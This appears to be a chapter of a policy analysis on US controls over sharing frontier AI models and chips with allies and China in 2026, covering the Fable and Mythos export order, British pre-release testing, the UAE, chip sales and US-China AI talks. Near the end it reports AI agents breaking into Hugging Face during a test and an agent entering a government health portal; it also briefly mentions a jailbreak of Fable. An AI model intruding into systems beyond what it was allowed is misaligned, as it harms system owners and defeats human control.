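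Anthropic described a narrower problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that officials had told it, only orally, about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

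The warning seems to have come at least partly from Amazon. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had taken concerns to senior officials that week. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the jailbreak to Amazon researchers. Amazon would not confirm any of this, and its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its views on security risks and that it does not disclose those conversations, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, but it also develops competing ones, so its commercial interests are weak evidence of its motive.

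The White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest official explanation. He wrote that officials had imposed the control reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The administration hoped Anthropic would solve the problem so that Fable could return.

If Sacks was right, the administration's target was the company, and allies lost access because of the legal tool that officials chose. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, but export law is about foreigners and gave officials no direct power over American users. The way the episode ended supports his account, because the known concessions came from Anthropic and no ally had to make any. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said he had lifted the controls after the company agreed to several steps, which according to DW included looking for security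 problems and dealing with them proactively.

The motive for the order is less certain because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026 and the two were still fighting over the label in court, so an official who wanted to punish the company had an opportunity. But OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one developer. Some members of Congress were uneasy about the method. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), a letter of 18 June to Lutnick, called the order a "significant new application" of export-control powers that raised questions for other AI companies too.

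### Britain loses early access and regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Developers submit their models voluntarily. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, and a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of a handful of organisations to see both Fable and Mythos before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, the American order had barred British nationals from using either model.

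On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. It was the first major model that the institute had not received before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

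Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

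The request was for a delay with no stated end date, and it had no legal force. It may also have been newer than the American official suggested, because the institute had tested OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. That test would fit the policy only if American testers had gone first. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but this is uncertain, because Anthropic's only public explanation was that the model was restricted to American organisations.

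The administration relented in October. On the 11th the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that neither the White House nor the two companies had immediately commented. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had been able to talk.

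This account of the cause comes from the side that gained from the change and had an interest in claiming the credit. Washington may have reversed its policy for its own reasons. For example, it may have finished the tests it wanted to do first, or felt more secure after President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The reports do not mention any British concession in return.

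Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. Britain had regained access for testing but, as before the dispute, could not train a model like Mythos 5.1.

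### What Five Eyes membership secured

The UKUSA agreement of 1946 between the United States and Britain grew into the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members share some of their most sensitive secrets, so one might expect the United States to have given the other four access to its AI before other countries.

Five Eyes membership did not bring an automatic exemption. The June order applied to Canadians and Britons as well as Russians, and the approved list two weeks later included no organisation from any partner country. The controls later ended for everyone at the same time. In September, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 even though the EU is outside the Five Eyes. That same week, Britain's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 became public.

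Britain regained early access in October, but its ministers did not attribute this to the intelligence partnership. Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and its tests are useful to the American companies that submit to them. That would give Washington a reason to favour Britain over another Five Eyes member without a comparable institute.

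Membership may have brought benefits visible only to the intelligence agencies. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations. The agency could share what it learns with its British counterpart without sharing the model. Intelligence sharing would then have continued while Washington withheld the technology, much as it did after the McMahon Act.

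### Chips and the diffusion rule

Allies that want to run or train their own models need American chips more than American models. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that would have set how many chips each country could buy.

The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen countries and territories, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Everyone else faced a limit. For most countries it was about 50,000 of the most advanced chips over three years, unless they or their companies made special security arrangements.

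Alliance ties did not decide which group a country fell into. The middle group included Israel and the NATO members Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. The top group included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. It also included all the Five Eyes partners, along with fourteen places outside that partnership. The Biden administration seems to have relied more on its judgement of whether a country would keep chips from reaching China.

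The rule would also have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most capable models, with companies from the favoured group largely exempt. As written, it treated Britain and Canada better than the June 2026 order did.

The rule never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule was burdensome for American companies and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. American chip makers had lobbied against it, warning that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

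For Poland and the others in the middle group, this removed a limit before it applied to them. But the administration did not give them a right to buy. It preferred to negotiate with one country at a time, which let it ask each buyer for something different.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first large test of this approach. Its leading AI company, G42, has close ties to the ruling family and once used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American officials feared that China could obtain American technology through G42. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chip exports to the UAE and several of its neighbours. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42.

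G42 had already begun to remove its Chinese hardware, and it also sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, with security assurances that the US and UAE governments had helped negotiate. The United States opened access much further in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi in the same week that his administration dropped the diffusion rule. The two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus, and the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home.

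In November 2025, many months after the leaders' announcement, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Officials had used the interval to settle conditions, as they did during a similar delay in American missile aid to France.

Of these cases, the UAE comes closest to accommodation. The United States first used licences to limit the UAE's computing capacity, then helped to build it. But the main American worry had been China, and the United States objected much less to an Emirati AI industry without Chinese partners. The UAE overcame American objections by changing suppliers and paying for data centres in the United States.

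The capability is also only partly independent, since American companies will operate much of the campus and the UAE will need new licences to replace its chips. But G42 can train models on the chips it owns, and Washington could not easily take those back. In July 2026 Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, was still asking for a say in the rules. He told Axios that the United States should include trusted partners in the process so they could apply similar controls, instead of having controls imposed on them.

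### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It links the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories, some of which also design nuclear weapons. The following month, the department announced that 24 organisations had agreed to contribute computing, models and expertise. Nearly all were American companies, and none was an allied government.

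That list is weak evidence of American opposition to allies' own AI work. Governments commonly build research programmes around their own companies, and leaving an ally out does not prevent it from doing the same work at home. Evidence that an ally had asked to join and been refused would be more informative, though even that refusal would concern access to American computers. The programme matters mainly because it could widen the gap between American and allied laboratories, which would make allies more dependent on the access Washington chooses to give.

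### Europe's own military AI

European armed forces depend heavily on the American company Palantir, whose software combines data from many sources to help commanders see a battle and choose targets. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system for its own headquarters in 2025. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (November 2026) that European defence ministries wanted to rely less on the company and on American technology generally. France has its own platform, Arcadia, and Germany and the Netherlands have been looking for alternatives.

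Two European companies could supply other parts of such a system. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, makes attack drones and the software that guides them. In 2025 its AI flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in tests, with a pilot on board who could take over. The French company Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing in February 2025, and the French armed forces later signed an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

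A European replacement for Palantir would give an army more control over its data and end Palantir's ability to cut off its software. But the army would probably still run the new software on American chips, so only its software would be independent of the United States.

The signs of Washington's attitude are mixed. Trump has criticised Europe for falling behind in technology and wants it to pay for more of its own defence. American investors have funded both Helsing and Mistral, and Nvidia has invested in Mistral and supplies it with chips. This looks more like encouragement than obstruction, although private investors do not speak for the government.

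On the other hand, American officials told European governments in 2025 that the United States wanted them to keep buying American weapons, and objected to EU plans that would favour European suppliers. That July, Trump also ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, partly so that allies would not turn to rivals' technology. Given these policies, the United States would presumably rather sell Europe an AI system than have it build its own. But NATO's guarantee of nuclear protection did not stop Britain from building a bomb, and a good offer of American AI might not stop France from building its own system.

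A sales campaign does not count as opposition in the sense used here. No American measure on record against Arcadia, Helsing or Mistral is comparable to the 1964 order on France, so the fact that they continue is not evidence of accommodation. Public silence would not prove that Washington approves either, because governments can press their allies in private. For example, historians learned how hard American officials had argued over Israel's reactor only after the archives opened.

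One possible explanation is that there is not yet much to oppose. European military AI helps defend Europe against Russia, which reduces the burden on the United States, and Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones. In the earlier calculation, the benefit b may already be at least as large as the harm h, which would leave Washington no reason to oppose the capability. Washington might object if a European system became good enough to replace American exports around the world, or if a European government wanted to use one in a conflict that the United States opposed.

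### The case for withholding

American officials have defended their restrictions mainly in terms of security. Lutnick justified both the relaxation of 26 June and the withdrawal of controls four days later by citing an assessment of "diversion risks", a phrase from his statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion happens when something exported to an approved customer ends up with someone else. Users of Mythos 5 do not receive its weights, so a customer cannot simply pass the model on. But a foreign intelligence service might get into an approved customer's account, and each new customer adds another account it could target.

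This is a reason to vet organisations carefully, but a weak reason to exclude every allied government while admitting more than 100 American companies. It would be a stronger reason if the allies' security were worse than that of all the companies, but no official has claimed that it is.

The official who defended the September request relied on timing instead. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, so the United States wanted to protect its own systems before sharing the model. This argument holds only if letting a British testing institute see a model would endanger American systems, and if that danger outweighs the value of whatever the institute might discover. It does not depend on distrust of Britain.

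Leverage is the third reason, though officials are less willing to say so about AI models than about other technology agreements. In December 2025 the White House suspended a deal with Britain on AI, quantum technology and nuclear power, signed during Trump's state visit that September. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Britain must first make substantial progress in trade talks, according to SITA's *Washington pozastavil implementáciu technologickej dohody s Britániou*. American officials were reportedly frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods.

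Axios sees a pattern of the United States using frontier models, chips and data centres to exert influence. Kissinger used missile aid to France in a similar way, and France's behaviour suggests that the method has limits. The administration dislikes the European Commission's AI rules, but in July 2026 a Commission spokesman said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", even though the EU was seeking access to Mythos.

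### The case for sharing

A group of security leaders wrote to Lutnick that the June order's controls amounted to the "unilateral disarmament" of Western cyber defence, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They pointed out that China's freely available models were only months behind the best American ones, and thought that its government probably had better ones in private. As some evidence of what allied defenders can do with these tools, Narayan said that two British government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

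The dispute depends largely on how long an American lead lasts and how defenders use it. If attackers will have a comparable model in six months and an American review takes one month, a British ministry that waits for the review has five months to repair its systems instead of six. That delay may be reasonable if it lets the United States protect its own systems first. If the review takes five months, or if officials never say when it will finish, the ministry loses most of its head start. A short delay with a fixed end is therefore much easier to defend than a ban on all foreigners.

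Chatham House also doubts that tighter restrictions can fully prevent valuable technology from spreading. It adds that withholding a finished model does not slow development of the next one and leaves allied governments less able to cope with a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash.

A second argument is about reliability. Within three weeks, allied users lost access to Fable and Mythos, saw American organisations regain one of them, and then regained both themselves. Companies often build models into other software, and the National Law Review warned that those connections could break without notice. A defence ministry that had built Mythos into a command system would have faced the same risk during an operation.

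Allies may respond by depending less on American suppliers. A. J. Bhadelia of Canada's Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit if they did, but British politicians have drawn a similar conclusion. Narayan argued in his October speech that Britain needs to develop more technology at home. UK Sovereign AI's *24 months* calls access to advanced AI as strategically significant as access to energy or ammunition. The British government has committed £1.6 billion to national AI companies and hardware, which is small compared with American spending.

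A white paper from the University of Surrey describes direct competition with the United States and China as all but impossible, and examines more limited ways to keep Britain's freedom of action. If that is right, unreliable access to American AI would lead Britain to build a modest fallback of its own, and Washington would have little reason to object. France and Germany, which already have the AI companies Mistral and Helsing, could go further.

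Supporters of sharing also argue that allies can take on some of the work. The British institute was among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release. In September the British government said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes restricted releases as part of a wider pattern in which access itself becomes a national-security question. An ally that tests models well gives Washington a reason to grant it access. The ally also learns more about how the best models behave, which could eventually help it build or adapt its own.

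### The episodes against the candidate conditions

Four of these episodes involve a change of policy that the seven candidate conditions might explain.

| Condition | Fable and Mythos controls lifted | British testing restored | Diffusion rule dropped | Chips for the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention has failed | Anthropic argued that other models could do the same; officials did not adopt the argument | No sign of it | Chip makers warned that buyers would turn to China | No; Washington could have kept refusing licences |
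| Shared adversary | Present throughout | Present throughout | China was the concern before and after | China was not a shared adversary |
| Alliance ties | Brought no exemption | Present throughout; may have helped the lobbying | Did not decide a country's group | No defence treaty |
| Shared intelligence | Brought no exemption | Present during both refusal and access | Five Eyes partners favoured, along with many others | No evidence that it mattered |
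| Influence in return | Concessions came from Anthropic | No known British concession | Left room for separate deals | Yes: investment and a break with Chinese suppliers |
| Limited risk of further spread | Yes, in officials' judgement | Possibly, after American testing | Not the reason given | Yes, through security conditions |
| Domestic law allows it | Yes; Commerce acted by letter | Yes; the request had no legal force | Yes; Commerce could drop its own rule | Yes, with licences |

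The law was a much smaller obstacle to restoring AI access than it had been to sharing nuclear weapons technology. Eisenhower needed Congress to change the law before he could share warhead designs with Britain, but Lutnick restored access to Mythos and Fable by withdrawing his own letter. AI policy can change within days, in either direction, so allies cannot treat the latest decision as settled.

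Britain shared an adversary with the United States and had a formal alliance and close intelligence ties with it, both when Britain lost early access and when it regained it. These factors may have made the reversal possible, but they do not explain its timing. The UAE had no defence treaty with the United States and did not treat China as an enemy, yet it obtained a large supply of chips by offering money and accepting conditions. A wealthier partner may get better terms than an ally that relies on old ties.

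Neither Genesis nor Europe's own military AI belongs in the table, because Washington did not first object and then relent in either case. European independence would become a test if the United States refused chips to a company such as Mistral or Helsing because of its military work. If Washington then supplied the chips while the company remained outside American control, that would resemble Nixon's decision to help France.

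## How the United States and China have treated each other's AI

American restrictions on allies' use of AI have mostly lasted weeks or months. The restrictions on China have been in place since 2022, and American officials have openly said they are meant to hold back the Chinese armed forces. The two countries have no alliance and no common enemy, yet in 2026 they began to negotiate over AI accidents and human control of military decisions.

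### The chip controls of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has said the aim is to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

The 2022 limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon designed versions for China with connections just slow enough to fall below the limit. In October 2023 BIS switched to measures of processing power and processing power relative to chip area, and the new versions exceeded the limits on both. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also covered more chip-making equipment and extended the licence requirements to 43 countries,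 to stop China from buying through middlemen. In December 2024 BIS added another 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

All of this was opposition, and it affected civilian companies as much as the army. Washington also used controls on chip-making equipment to try to delay the day when China would no longer need American chips.

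### The H20 reversal and the H200 licences

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules with the H20, a chip with much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, which made it poor for training large models but good for running finished ones. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which stopped its sales to China. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and he tied the decision to trade talks in which Washington wanted more Chinese rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

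China's government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door, but Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20 anyway. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales out of $57 billion in total revenue.

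That December, Trump offered China a better chip, the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power and is good for training as well as running models. The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Under the licence terms of January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and China could receive no more than half the volume sold to American customers. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short, check who the customers were and keep the chips away from military users.

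In November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He gave no figure, and he had a reason to play down the sales, which critics said armed a rival. But his account is consistent with what happened to the H20.

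Chinese companies placed few orders, but many of them were renting American chips in other countries to get the computing power they lacked. The reluctance to buy therefore seems to have come more from the Chinese government, which wants a domestic chip industry, than from the companies that train models.

### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of chip sales expect them to keep China dependent on American chips. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Chinese chip makers lose customers, money and experience, and Nvidia gains revenue that it can spend on research. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Trump said that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). But he wanted to sell only "older chips" and said he would accept selling none.

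Opponents answer that the sales give China computing power while it is short of it, and that nobody can reliably keep a chip's output from the army. Even if a licence names a civilian buyer, that company can train a model and sell it to the armed forces. Democrats in Congress warned against looser limits during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

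Much of the disagreement is about timing. In an invented example, China's own factories will give it 100 units of computing power next year and 500 in five years. American chip sales would add 50 next year but take customers from Chinese chip makers, who would reach only 400 in five years. The United States would therefore face a stronger rival next year (150 instead of 100) but, if it then stopped selling, a weaker one in five years (400 instead of 500). Someone who expects the next two years of AI to decide the military balance should oppose the sales, while someone who expects a long contest may favour them.

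The example also assumes that China lets its chip makers lose customers, but China has tried hard to prevent this. A country that fears dependence can buy a few American chips to fill a gap and reserve the rest of its market for its own industry, which leaves the United States with little revenue and hardly any influence.

The H200 sales to China are better described as limited capability assistance within a policy of opposition than as acceptance of Chinese military AI. The buyer gets computing power that the seller cannot easily take back, but Washington continued to screen buyers for military ties and hold back its newer chips. A government that had accepted Chinese military AI would have no reason to do either. American policy towards Pakistan in the 1980s similarly combined aid with export controls.

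Washington has also relaxed controls in exchange for trade concessions. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year, although China was no less a military rival than before (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). A government can therefore relax a control as a concession in trade talks and restore it later.

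### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them without bringing them into China. For example, it could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as demand fell in China.

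BIS restricted this trade on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H200s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for many ordinary business uses but far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them.

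The rule also covers chips installed in data centres. An operator that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre will not tell them, BIS will presume that the suppliers knew of a forbidden use.

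The law is less settled than the policy. BIS had earlier advised that export controls did not apply to renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its October 2023 rule has always covered them. American law hindered assistance in the nuclear cases, but here it may hinder opposition if a data centre challenges the rule in court.

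The administration was divided over the rule. According to KJZZ, Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more cautious. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. It came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but lawyers had long expected such a rule.

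### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Beijing saw such talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a way to manage specific risks. In Lima later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

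The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, and officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributed this to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump visited Beijing that May, and China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed on talks between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

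At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. They also agreed to create what a White House fact sheet calls a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both commitments. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

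Trump made clear that he meant to share little. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments also did not explain what kind of incident the channel was for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that he expected a warning if an AI agent broke into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he thought the channel would be for serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report such incidents so that it could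 warn the other.

On 10 November, Bessent announced a further plan, under which the two sides expected to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could make Chinese models safer for everyone. But a test that reveals a model's weaknesses also helps its developer improve it, so the two sides would have to choose the tests carefully to limit the exchange to safety.

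The incident channel is probably not working yet. Officials still had to settle the details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Neither Bessent nor Chinese state media reported in their accounts of the meeting that the channel had opened.

### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said both sides held that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

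VOA later reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's published account is also less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying the state news agency, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words about AI in general at the White House in September. He may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have given a general remark a more definite meaning.

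Even if Bessent's wording was exact, it leaves much undefined. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do or how anyone would check. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but may contribute little to it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice.

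A private understanding can last even if its terms are undefined, as the one between Nixon and Meir did. But an Israeli nuclear test would have been hard to miss, whereas neither the United States nor China could easily tell whether a person or a program had ordered an attack by the other.

Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details. A day earlier, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

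### Opposition and risk reduction at the same time

The November rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent led the talks with China, and his department also helped write the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI safety.

Controls on chips limit how much AI China can build, while talks about incidents reduce the danger from whatever it builds anyway. A government that expects its controls to work only partly therefore has a reason to want both. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

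| Measure | Classification | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment controls, 2022–2024 | Opposition | Aimed at the armed forces, but they also restrict civilian AI |
| H20 and H200 sales | Capability assistance | Limited, paid for and little used; newer chips stay off limits |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Opposition | Small rentals remain legal |
| Incident channel | Safety assistance | Agreed, but not known to be working |
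| Exchange of testing practices | Safety assistance | Planned; could also improve the models |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Closest to acceptance | Takes military AI on both sides for granted; unwritten |

The understanding on military decisions comes closest to acceptance because it would regulate how China uses military AI without asking China to give it up. But Washington had tightened its controls that same week, so its opposition had not ended.

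The two policies can still interfere with each other. A government will be slower to report an accident if doing so reveals how advanced its models are or where its computers are vulnerable, and it has more to hide from a country trying to slow it down. China could also refuse to help on safety unless the United States loosens its chip controls. Brookings lists the relationship between the dialogue and the controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle. Triolo thought the channel would last only if the two sides could protect the sensitive information passing through it.

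### Whether a common danger can replace a shared adversary

Most of the conditions that might have softened American policy towards an ally's weapons are missing between the United States and China. China is not an American ally and shares little intelligence with Washington. The two governments agree that Iran must not have nuclear weapons, but neither needs the other's AI to prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States gave China information on Soviet forces because both feared Moscow. Today there is no third state that both fear, and Trump and Xi met the Russian president together in Shenzhen.

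Evidence on whether prevention has failed is mixed. Trump's remark that China would make its own chips suggests he thinks controls cannot work forever, but Bessent's estimate that Chinese chips are many years behind is a reason to keep the controls. There is clearer evidence that the administration seeks influence, since it has used chips and controls in trade talks with China. This motive explains the chip sales better than it explains the safety talks, in which each side has so far offered little that the other could lose.

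The remaining possibility is a danger to both countries that doesn't come from a rival state. Hackers or terrorists could use AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons, and AI systems can do harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal, and such agents can reach systems in China too.

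The timing in 2026 gives this explanation some support. Trump's officials had ignored advice to continue the Geneva talks, then resumed them within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. Eisenhower's promise to Britain likewise followed a new danger, Sputnik. Chinese experts also describe the problem as a shared one. Li Yan, who directs an institute at a state think tank in Beijing, argues in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that the risks of AI have no borders and that even the most complete national regulation could not contain them. Li proposes early warnings, incident notification and agreed limits on the most dangerous behaviour.

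These events have other possible explanations. The two presidents were already meeting to extend a trade truce, and an AI dialogue was an easy result to announce. Biden and Xi had started talks without Mythos, so alarm over one model was not necessary for talks. If fear of accidents were a powerful cause, the agents' attacks that summer should have led to more than they did. In September Trump still wanted to keep American AI closed to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

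A common danger also creates different incentives from a shared adversary. A stronger French missile force was useful to the United States against the Soviet Union. If the threat is accidents, the United States gains from safer Chinese AI but not from stronger Chinese AI, which may itself cause accidents.

Suppose a Chinese system has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do 100 units of harm to the United States. An American safety method that halved the chance would be worth 5 units to Washington, which should share it unless doing so would also strengthen China in ways that harmed the United States by more than 5 units. This calculation gives no reason to sell China more chips, which might well raise the chance of an accident. The exception would be AI for defence, such as a model that finds and repairs flaws in software that both countries use. Greater Chinese capability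 of this kind could make Americans safer too, but the same model could find flaws for Chinese hackers to exploit.

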